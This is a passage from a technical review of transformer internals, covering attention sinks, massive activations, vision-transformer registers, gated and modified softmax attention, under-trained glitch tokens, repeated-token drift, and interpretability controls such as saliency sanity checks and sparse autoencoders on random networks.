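To test this explanation, they trained models with a function that weakens the gradients reaching short value vectors, which attention sinks tend to have. In a 0.3-billion-parameter model, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times. The massive activations shrank clearly, but the attention sinks remained. The result was similar in a control model that applied the same modification to the gradients but left the forward computation unchanged.

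The control makes this the best evidence so far about why massive activations grow during training. Most other experiments edit a finished model and change both the length and the direction of a hidden state. But Chen and colleagues tested only Llama-style models with up to 1 billion parameters, and they did not rule out that the data, the optimizer or numerical precision contributes.

In this account, the sink comes first and the spike is a response to it, the reverse of the usual explanation. This is compatible with Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who describe how a spike supports a sink in a trained model. The sink and the spike could strengthen each other during training. A weak sink would concentrate gradients, the resulting spike would make the sink's key more constant, and more heads could then use the sink.

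Attention may not be the only cause, because Fahradyan and colleagues report massive activations in networks without any attention, including a simple network for handwritten digits and an image classifier called ResNet18. They argue that large values make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. A neuron with weights w and bias b switches on or off where w · x + b = 0, and the distance of an input x from that boundary is

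|w · x + b| / ‖w‖

A very large entry in x usually increases this distance, so a small disturbance is less likely to switch the neuron. In a small GPT model, zeroing the four largest activations reduced the share of predictions that survived a deliberate disturbance from 59% to 2%, while zeroing four random ones left it at 57%. But accuracy without the disturbance also fell, from 63% to 26%, so zeroing the largest activations may simply have broken the model. Replacing them with average values would have been more informative. It is also unclear whether these are massive activations, because Fahradyan and colleagues tracked the sum of the three largest activations, which can grow without any one of them being thousands of times the median.

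### Compression valleys

Researchers had separately noticed that a text's hidden states seem to become much simpler in a model's middle layers. They write the states as a matrix X with one row per token and use entropy to measure how evenly its variation is spread over different directions. Entropy is low when a few directions dominate, and its drop in the middle layers is called a compression valley.

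Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that massive activations must produce such a valley. Let M be the squared length of the first token's hidden state, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. The strongest direction in the matrix, with singular value σ₁, then satisfies

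σ₁² ≥ M + αR

This holds because the matrix contains M + αR along the first token's own direction, and the strongest direction must contain at least that much. In the LLaMA2-7B example, M is about 8.8 million, while an ordinary token contributes about 1,000. Even with 1,000 other tokens, the first token's direction accounts for at least about 90% of the total.

Across several models, changes in the length of the first token's hidden state correlated at −0.9 with changes in the entropy. But the theorem would hold even if the other 1,000 hidden states had not changed. Much of the entropy valley may therefore be a property of one token, just as much of BERT's apparent anisotropy came from one dimension. The paper's broader theory, that models mix information in early layers, compress it in the middle and refine it at the end, needs evidence that the other tokens are also compressed.

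### Do sinks depend on massive activations?

The strongest evidence that massive activations produce attention sinks comes from an intervention in LLaMA3 8B. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token. The token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, instead of reaching about 100 times their length, and the share of attention heads with a sink fell from 85–100% to zero. This model evidently relies on that block to form its sinks. But the intervention removed the block's entire output for the token, not just the massive activation, so other parts of that output may also have mattered.

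Other experiments show that sinks can exist without massive activations. Chen and colleagues' models kept their sinks when the spikes shrank, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw the same after changing the normalization. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that removing the sink token's value vector can bring back suppressed sinks without any massive activations. This fits the no-op explanation, since a token without a value vector adds nothing to a head's output. According to the paper, sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between those tokens and the sink.

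Shi and colleagues attribute sinks to the near-constant hidden state rather than to softmax. This is hard to reconcile with the sigmoid experiments by Gu and colleagues, in which sinks depended on whether the attention weights had to sum to one. The two explanations are compatible if softmax creates the need for a sink and the near-constant hidden state makes a particular token suitable as one.

The mechanism may also not explain every sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes secondary sinks in some language models that differ fundamentally from those at the beginning-of-sequence token. Researchers don't yet know why these sinks emerge during training or why later fine-tuning strengthens them.

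## Can these patterns be designed away, and is anything lost?

If attention heads need somewhere to put attention they cannot use, a designer can add a place for it so that they don't use a token from the input. One of the first groups to do this worked on images and had a different explanation of the problem.

### Spare tokens for images

A vision transformer's tokens are image patches, usually with an added [CLS] token. The attention maps of one such model, DINO, were so clean that a program called LOST could use them to find objects without any labels. LOST worked poorly with DINO's successor, DINOv2. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to a small number of patches with very long vectors. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch vectors had a length below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150. These patches drew heavy attention, although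 most lay in plain background and looked much like their neighbours. The long vectors appeared around the middle layers, after about a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single patch vectors to find out what information they contained. The classifiers identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch and 22.8% of the time from an outlier. But the outliers contained more information about the whole image. Classifiers identified the type of aircraft in a picture 79.1% of the time from one outlier, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary patch. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories (69.0% and 65.8%). The team concluded that large models reuse uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

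They therefore added a few learned tokens that carry no part of the image, which they called registers, and discarded them at the end of the network. One register removed the visible artefacts, and the team used four. The table shows results without and with registers:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Object discovery with LOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 35.3 → 55.4 |
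| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 38.8 → 37.1 |

The large gains are in object discovery, which depends directly on clean maps. OpenCLIP did slightly worse at this task even though its outliers also disappeared, so removing outliers does not always help.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026), a replication, confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 model but not all of them for other models. Small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP also had outliers, so size alone does not determine whether they form. In the second-largest DINOv2 model, some patches drew heavy attention without having unusually long vectors. In vision models, as in language models, heavy attention therefore does not always coincide with large values.

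### Do registers store anything the model needs?

"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" (2024) tested the storage explanation by replacing every register's vector, in every layer, with its average over 10,000 training images, so that the registers could no longer carry information about the current image. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, going from 81.9% to 81.7% in the smallest of four DINOv2 models and staying at 87.0% in the largest, ViT-G. In ViT-G, massive activations occurred in only one of the four registers, which also received most of the attention from [CLS]. The paper concluded that registers act as constant biases.

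Registers can still contain useful information. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) found that a classifier reached 83.1% on ImageNet from a single trained register. The two results are compatible, because a register can contain information that the rest of the network hardly uses. The replacement experiment measured only classification, so the contents of registers might still matter for segmentation or depth estimation.

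Jiang and colleagues also found a way to add registers without retraining. In one OpenCLIP model, fewer than ten neurons in a single feed-forward block had consistently high activations at the outlier patches. They appended an extra token, initially all zeros, and copied each neuron's highest activation to it. When they set those neurons to zero at every image patch, the outliers moved to the new token. In DINOv2, this method raised the segmentation score from 48.2 to 49.1 and left ImageNet accuracy at 86.3%. Trained registers gave the same segmentation score and 86.7% accuracy.

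When Jiang and colleagues set the neurons to zero instead of moving their activations out of the image, the OpenCLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%. The model evidently depends on the large values, but they do not have to be in the image. Jiang and colleagues also report that an attention bias can replace them, which supports the idea that the large values act as biases.

Registers now appear in new designs from the start. *ViT-5* (2026), for example, uses four in all its models.

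### Letting a language model's heads do nothing

The remedies for language models differ mainly in what they add to the attention formula. With sⱼ for the score of token j and vⱼ for its value vector, a head's ordinary output is

o = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

**A sink token.** The simplest remedy leaves this formula alone and starts every training text with the same learned token. Xiao and colleagues trained two models with 160 million parameters, one with this sink token and one without. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, the model with the sink token needed to keep only that token when the sliding window moved on, while the ordinary model needed to keep four initial tokens.

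**Softmax-off-by-one.** In 2023, Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator:

o = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ / (1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

This has the same effect as adding a token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. The weights on the real tokens can then sum to less than one, but the total is small only if their scores are low enough. Nine tokens with scores of −5 get 6% of the attention in total, while nine with scores of −2 still get 55%. According to MIT HAN Lab, a model trained this way still needed several initial tokens to remain stable, so it had presumably formed sinks anyway.

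**Key and value biases.** Each head can instead learn an extra key k′ and an extra value v′ that do not belong to any token. With q for the current query and s′ = q · k′ / √d,

o = (exp(s′) v′ + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ) / (exp(s′) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" compares three small GPT-2 models: an ordinary one, one with a sink token, and one with learned key and value biases in each attention head. All three predicted text equally well, but massive activations disappeared only in the model with biases. This is likely because a sink token still has to pass through the layers to produce a suitable key in each, whereas the biases give every head its key directly.

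**A learned scalar.** OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a smaller addition, one learned number b per head:

o = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

Softmax-off-by-one is the special case b = 0. With b = 3, the nine tokens with scores of −2 would get about 6% of the attention instead of 55%. *Heads of Security* (2026) gives an equivalent procedure of appending b to the scores, applying softmax and discarding b's share. The larger gpt-oss model has 64 heads in each of 36 layers, so one b per head adds only 2,304 parameters to the model's 117 billion. This probably helps most in the half of the layers where a token can attend only within a 128-token window, because the first token soon falls outside that window.

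The scalar did not fully remove the original patterns. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found massive activations at the first token of gpt-oss-20b, along with sinks whose strength alternated between layers. They suggest the model still needs the first token to supply a constant output because the scalar has no value vector. That fits the GPT-2 experiment with biases, but it fits less well with Gu and colleagues' finding that an extra key with a value of zero absorbed most sinks. The scalar may instead be too inflexible, since it is the same for every query, whereas Gu and colleagues' key could match some queries better than others.

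MIT HAN Lab also speculates that the scalar helped OpenAI store gpt-oss in about four bits per weight. This seems doubtful, because the four-bit format applies to weights, while outliers mainly cause trouble when engineers quantize activations.

### Gated attention

A gate acts after the softmax and can switch off a head's output whatever its attention weights are:

o′ = o ⊙ σ(xW)

Here x is the current token's normalized hidden state, W is a learned matrix and σ is the sigmoid function, which gives values between 0 and 1. Bondarenko and colleagues had used gates in 2023 to make models easier to quantize. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants, mostly in a model with 15 billion parameters that uses about 2.5 billion of them for each token. The activation column gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged over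 layers:

| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One value for each dimension of each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One value for each head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Applied to the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Unable to go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

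The first successful gate was closed most of the time, with an average value of 0.116. When Qiu and colleagues used a gate that could cut a head's output by at most half, the sink returned almost in full. A gate replaces the sink only if it can silence a head, which is good evidence that sinks and gates do the same job.

The same row complicates the claim that removing sinks makes a model better, because the gate that could not close still achieved almost half of the improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the extra non-linear step between the value and output matrices, which is unrelated to sinks.

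Gates also made training more stable. With a high learning rate, a 1.7-billion-parameter model without gates failed to train, while the same model with gates improved slightly. Using one gate value per head adds only 1.6 million parameters to the 15-billion-parameter model, and the gates increase running time by less than 2%.

### Separating sinks from spikes

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, most of them on 100 billion tokens, and changed one part of the setup at a time. This is the most systematic comparison so far:

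| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalizing block outputs as well as inputs | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalizing only queries and keys on the input side | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate per head that depends on the hidden state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
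| Gate per head that is the same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Training loss only at positions 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Normalizing a block's output limits how much the block can add to the residual stream. Ignoring learned scales, a block in a model with 4,096 dimensions could add at most 64 to any dimension. This shrank the spikes, but about as many heads had sinks as before. The bounded function even increased the number of sinks, although it acts on each dimension separately and cannot turn a spike into a near-constant vector. A standard model may use spikes to build its sinks, but it can evidently learn other ways to build them.

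The feed-forward block that normally amplifies the spike isn't essential either. When the team replaced all feed-forward blocks with attention blocks, 73.9% of heads had a sink, although the largest activation was only 637. Head size mattered much more. With 8 dimensions per head instead of 128, only 4.1% of heads had a sink, which the team attributes to too little room to separate the sink's key from the others. That model also had a worse perplexity, 11.3, so the small heads may have damaged it in other ways.

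The paper describes per-head gates as eliminating sinks entirely, but 6.4% of heads still had one. A gate that ignored the input left most sinks in place, as Qiu and colleagues also found. Using a single gate value for all heads was only partly effective (31.2%), presumably because different heads need to be idle at different times.

### Training only on long contexts

The last two rows of the table come from models that saw complete texts but received no training signal for predictions near the beginning. Leaving out these early predictions had a much larger effect on sinks than changing the maximum text length, where sinks appeared in 42.1% of heads at 256 tokens and 46.0% at 4,096. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help a model make short-range predictions, by letting some heads ignore distant text. This fits poorly with the over-mixing account, which would lead us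 to expect sinks in a model trained for long contexts.

However, spikes grew about tenfold in the same models, so something at those tokens still mattered a great deal. The model didn't have to predict anything at a thousand or more early tokens, so it could use them for other purposes. If the team counted only sinks at the first token, as Gu and colleagues did, some of the missing sinks might have moved to other early tokens. Counting attention to the whole untrained stretch would test this.

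Another experiment links sinks to the positions where a model has to predict. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained tiny models to find a value hidden in a sequence. The first token received 31.6% of the attention on average when the models had to predict every token, but only 4.9% when they had to predict just the answer. Accuracy was similarly low in both cases, at about a third, and the first token's share varied widely among the three models that predicted every token (45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%). If larger models vary even a fraction as much between training runs, small differences in the 7-billion-parameter table mean little.

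### By-product or useful function?

Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that spikes and sinks occur together because of incidental design choices, and that designers can suppress either without a measurable loss in language modelling. The case is strong for spikes, because several changes to normalization nearly removed them without adding an obvious substitute, and perplexity stayed the same or improved.

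Similar perplexity without sinks shows only that something else can replace them. The most effective replacement was a gate that can silence a head depending on the current token, which is what a sink already does. Qiu and colleagues describe sinks as an implicit form of gating. To show that the function is unnecessary, researchers would have to train a model whose heads have no way to be idle and find that it predicts just as well. Qiu and colleagues came closest with the gate that could not close, but sinks returned in that model.

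Perplexity can also miss differences that appear in other tests. Qiu and colleagues trained models to handle 32,000 tokens, then used a standard method to extend the limit to 128,000. Before the extension, the models with and without gates scored almost the same on a long-context test at 32,000 tokens (79.8 and 79.5). Afterwards, at 128,000 tokens, the model with gates scored 58.8 and the one without scored 31.7. The team suggests that a sink tuned to the original position encoding adapts poorly when that encoding changes, but offers no rigorous explanation. On this evidence, replacing sinks with gates loses nothing and makes a model easier to extend.

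Some sinks may also do harm in finished models. A survey by Su and colleagues describes ACT, a method that identifies harmful sinks while a model is running and moves some of their attention to other tokens. ACT improved accuracy on various tasks without retraining. Sinks could still be useful for letting a head stay idle, with the harm arising when the head should be using information from other tokens.

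### What released models use

Two of the remedies have reached widely used open models. Su and colleagues list MiMo-V2-Flash and gpt-oss as models with a learned scalar in each head. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) notes that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has gated attention. Arcee's Trinity, released in January 2026, also has it, and Raschka (2026) reports in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that Trinity's gates reduce sinks and improve its handling of long texts. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a new small model called Olala combined gates with another attention design in November 2026.

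Many recent models also replace most of their softmax attention. Qwen3-Next uses three layers of linear attention for every layer of gated attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes the same ratio with a newer kind of linear layer, Kimi Delta Attention. Such a layer keeps a table of fixed size instead of storing a key and a value for every token. For each new token, it looks up the value stored under that token's key, compares it with the new value and writes the difference into the table. The layer has no softmax over tokens, so it does not have to divide a fixed total of attention among them. The remaining softmax layers can still form sinks.

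Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context of one million tokens, combines both approaches. According to Rizwan and colleagues' summary of its design, 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention and the other 24 use gated attention. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that is also designed for million-token contexts but keeps attention over stored entries. The model compresses the keys and values of several tokens into one entry and lets each token attend only to the highest-scoring entries.

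It is unclear whether sinks remain absent at a million tokens. Qiu and colleagues tested models only up to 128,000 tokens, and for Kimi K3 at a million tokens, Rizwan and colleagues found only benchmark scores, not measurements of attention. Rizwan and colleagues' own experiments don't settle the question, because they used models with about one million parameters and inputs of at most 768 tokens. Adding a gate lowered attention to the first token only from 31.6% to 26.1%, well within the variation between runs. The gates had also barely learned to close, with an average value of 0.69.

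Rizwan and colleagues have set criteria in advance for testing Kimi K3. They will count the problem as fixed if the first token receives less than 5% of the attention at every length, and as not fixed if it receives more than 20% at any length. But a fixed percentage is easier to stay under as texts get longer. In their ungated model, the first token's share fell from 31.6% at 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768, while the ratio of that share to an even split rose from 30 to 97.

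## What became of other odd observations, and which ones misled?

Other groups later found attention sinks and massive activations in many models. Researchers also traced some other oddities to causes inside the network, but several apparent discoveries were artifacts of the methods used to study it rather than something the network had learned.

### Tokens that models could not repeat

In the forum post *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) grouped the initial vectors of GPT tokens by similarity. They then looked up the token nearest to each group's centre, expecting a typical member. The same few strings kept appearing whatever the group was about, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these tokens were among the closest to the average of all 50,257 vectors, as Rumbelow and Watkins guessed after first wrongly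 guessing that the tokens had the shortest vectors.

A token near the overall average can be the nearest one to a group's centre without belonging to the group. Suppose the members of a group differ from its centre by 0.1 in each of 768 dimensions, so they are 0.1 × √768 ≈ 2.8 away from it. If the centre differs from the overall average by 0.05 in each dimension, a token at the average is about 1.4 away, closer than any member.

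When the two researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". They then asked an early GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, and retested the few thousand failures on ChatGPT. This left 374 tokens, of which they judged about 133 "truly weird". Many of the rest were fragments such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed as "website".

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested, as a "possible, partial explanation", that some tokens might have had almost no training because OpenAI built the vocabulary from scraped web pages but trained the models on more carefully selected text. Rumbelow and Watkins had no good argument for why such tokens would lie near the average, and in GPT-2 XL the same kind of token lay as far from it as possible.

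Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned this explanation into a test. Most models have two vectors for each token, one for reading it and one for computing its score as the next token. If a token is absent from a training step, its input vector gets no correction, and only weight decay acts on it. Over time the vector shrinks towards zero or stays near its small starting value. The output vectors behave differently because every step lowers the scores of all the wrong tokens. Tokens that are never right therefore all move in a similar direction. With u for the average output vector of tokens known to be unused, and eₜ for that of token t, Land and Bartolo measure

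distance(t) = 1 − cos(eₜ, u)

A small distance suggests that token t had little training. By this reasoning, unused tokens should resemble one another, but their position relative to the rest of the vocabulary can vary. That may be why they were near the average in one model and far from it in another. Vector length, an idea that Rumbelow and Watkins had dropped, also helped Land and Bartolo find such tokens in GPT-J, including "SolidGoldMagikarp".

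The researchers checked these indicators on OLMo because its training data is public. The indicators tracked how often each token occurred in training, from the rarest tokens to the most common. The researchers also prompted the model to repeat tokens, and counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1%. They confirmed 191 tokens when they tested nearly the whole vocabulary, and 175 with only the most suspicious 2%.

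The best evidence for the cause comes from models that share a tokenizer but not their training data:

| Model | Origin of the tokenizer | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Made for GPT-2 | 67 of 999 tested |
| GPT-J 6B | Taken from GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | Taken from GPT-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Taken from GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

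"SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, so the fault comes from a mismatch between the vocabulary and the training text, not from the string itself. For StarCoder2, a model for program code, Land and Bartolo traced some odd tokens to single documents, such as a file that demonstrated very long variable names.

In the models tested, severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. Under-training explains why a model fails on these tokens, but not why it responded to one with "distribute" and to another with an insult.

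### Models that lose the thread when repeating a word

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues reported that language models asked to repeat one word many times eventually drift into unrelated text. They noticed that the hidden states of the repeated word approached that of the beginning-of-sequence token, but had only an intuitive explanation. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the failure to the mechanism that creates attention sinks.

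In LLaMA2-7B, heads in the first layer tend to attend to any token except the one they are processing. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output differs from that of the other tokens. In the second layer, a couple of feed-forward neurons respond to this difference and write very large values into the hidden state. Sun, Chen and colleagues had seen massive activations appear in this same layer.

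A long run of one word can produce nearly the same output. The model marks position by rotating queries and keys but leaves the value vectors alone, so all copies of the word have the same value vector v in the first layer. If k other tokens with average value vector u come before n copies, and a head spreads its attention evenly, its output is

o = (n · v + k · u) / (n + k)

With 10 other tokens and 990 copies, the output is 99% v, which is almost what the word would produce alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove that the state of the last copy converges to that of the single word as n grows, even when attention is not uniform. Gu and colleagues had already observed the extreme case, where a text made of one repeated token has the same hidden state at every position.

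Two interventions support the explanation. When the team set the responsible neurons to zero, the hidden states of both the first token and the repeated words lost much of their unusual length. They also edited the model so that one such neuron could respond only at the first position, and the drift stopped in the examples they show. On five standard benchmarks, the edit changed LLaMA2's scores by between −0.18 and +0.97 points. Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible, but Mistral's scores fell on all five, by 0.48 to 1.11 points, so the edit may slightly harm that model's performance.

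The explanation is incomplete. Repeating some words, such as "dust", did not produce sinks in LLaMA2. The neurons had counterparts in LLaMA-1, LLaMA-3 and Mistral, but the team found the first layer's particular behaviour only in LLaMA2. They also could not say why the text that follows the repeated words sometimes comes from the training data.

### Hidden states that grow with depth

Heimersheim and Turner independently noticed that hidden states grow longer from layer to layer, Heimersheim in the smallest GPT-2 and Turner in GPT-2 XL. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023) reports that the length in GPT-2 XL grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, almost a fivefold increase. They left the first token of the text out of their averages because its hidden state grew far faster at first. They noted that this token cannot attend to others and is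 therefore predictable, and later explanations of massive activations start from the same fact.

The steady growth in the residual stream's length is puzzling because normalization fixes the length of every block's input, yet later blocks write longer vectors into the stream. Heimersheim and Turner considered two explanations. The weights of later layers might produce larger outputs, or the stream might come to contain more features, which could increase a block's output even though its input's length is fixed.

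They found evidence for the first. In the attention blocks, the matrices that turn inputs into outputs grew at about the same rate as the outputs. For the feed-forward blocks, they used random inputs of a fixed size, and the outputs still grew at the expected rate in layers 30 to 43. Random inputs are an imperfect substitute for real hidden states, because they activated about four times as many neurons and produced much larger outputs. No single feed-forward weight matrix grew at the expected rate. Part of the growth seems to come from a rise in the share of active neurons between about layers 5 and 20.

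A block output at right angles to the stream must be about 30% as long as the stream to lengthen it by 4.5%, since √(1 + 0.30²) ≈ 1.045. An output in the same direction needs to be only 4.5% as long. The measured outputs were too short to explain the growth if they were at right angles to the stream, so they must point partly in the stream's direction.

The reason training produces this growth is still a guess. Heimersheim and Turner suggest that normalization makes it hard for a block to delete old information precisely, but easy to outweigh it with larger new vectors. At 4.5% growth per layer, anything written into the stream loses almost three quarters of its relative size within 30 layers. They did not test whether the model benefits from this. They also had not expected hidden states to become shorter in places, as happened in some of EleutherAI's models. Later work on massive activations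 shows that blocks can cancel even a huge value if it is predictable, so deletion is sometimes possible.

### A neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) began with the usual method of collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most. Their "neurons" were dimensions of BERT's last hidden state for [CLS]. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, while those from novels were about people taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

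As a control, the team repeated the analysis on four datasets. They found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, so an interpretation based on one dataset often failed on another. They also included sets of sentences chosen at random and sets that scored highest on random directions, without telling the annotators whether a set was random. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the sets chosen at random. The patterns were therefore mostly real properties of the sentences, but they were not evidence that a neuron had a special meaning. Szegedy and colleagues had found the same similarity between neurons and random directions in image networks eight years earlier.

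Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how the data are arranged. The four datasets occupy different regions of the space of hidden states, and similar sentences lie close together within each region. The highest-scoring sentences in almost any direction are therefore likely to include neighbours with something in common. Unusual sentences strengthened the illusion, which persisted without them. The 1% of Quora sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of the top places.

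Some dimensions did relate consistently to particular words. The researchers sorted each dataset into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common across the groups. This happened for 23 to 30% of dimension-word pairs in a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce. By chance, it would happen for 1.7% of pairs in one dataset and for fewer than one in ten million in all four, if the datasets were independent.

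Later researchers have tried to avoid the illusion by using more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) draws its examples from the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and reports that each neuron's top examples came from at least two of them. This is a weaker check than analysing each dataset separately, and the paper acknowledges that a neuron might still respond most strongly in only one kind of text.

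### Explanations that ignore the network

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly matter for a network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the answer's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output back. Plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation and from Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM, hardly changed, even though the random weights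 had erased what the networks had learned.

In a second control, the team trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize the answers. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images. Maps from two other methods, which multiply the gradient by the image or do something similar, still looked right after randomization, but they no longer agreed with the original maps on whether a pixel counted for or against the answer. The image's outline remains visible whatever the gradient is, because the image is one factor in the product.

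A network's architecture alone can also produce convincing saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single convolutional layer, where a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby units are on. In a uniform area the same units are on everywhere, so the gradient is constant, but it changes at an edge. A random filter can therefore outline a bird about as well as a trained one. An ordinary edge detector produced very similar pictures without using a network.

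*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images used. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a good explanation and an edge detector will highlight much the same pixels. The paper used images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct answer. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for one with random weights. The original test still shows that a plausible map is poor evidence about a network, but a method that fails the test on one kind of image does not necessarily ignore the weights on others.

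### Interpretable features in random networks

The same control later exposed a problem with sparse autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with copies whose weights were random numbers of similar size. The researchers trained autoencoders on both. For each of 100 directions per autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation, then used it to try to identify which marked tokens activated the direction.

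In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a further control, the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, and scores fell nearly to chance. The scoring procedure therefore detects something that can be present without training. In small models, the trained version scored higher, as Bricken and colleagues had found in their one-layer model.

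One likely reason is that text is sparse before a network processes it, since most words and topics are absent from any given sentence. If a token's vector is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zero features and D contains their directions, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change, but the same sparse list z remains for an autoencoder to recover. The researchers also found that random networks might make their inputs even sparser, and did not settle which effect matters more.

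Trained and random networks did differ on another measure, the range of tokens each direction responded to. In later layers, this range widened in trained networks but stayed at one or a few tokens in random ones. A direction that responds only to "the" is easy to explain, so it scores well, but it reveals little about what the network computes. The researchers claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders find something of value in trained networks, not that they find nothing.

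Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the network. Autoencoders with restricted random parts scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to a model's answers. "Random" is slightly misleading, because in the version that came close to full training on reconstruction and interpretability, each direction could move as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. A direction could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to its start, so the autoencoder could learn a good deal.

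The low recovery rate in the synthetic test also did not apply to every design. TopK recovered 43% of the features when some were much rarer than others. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three designs recovered almost none.

### Choosing the right control

Another check is to repeat the training from a different random start. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using autoencoders with about 131,000 directions on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, and found that only 30% of the features reappeared. They concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

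Features that do not reappear across training runs can still reflect something real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have little effect individually. But groups of unstable features can span the same small subspace in every run. For example, an autoencoder can describe the same plane using a different pair of directions in each run.

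Likewise, the claim that a few of BERT's dimensions become extreme outliers would pass this check, but a claim about dimension 308 would not.

For random weights, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal test. Researchers apply their method to many randomized networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

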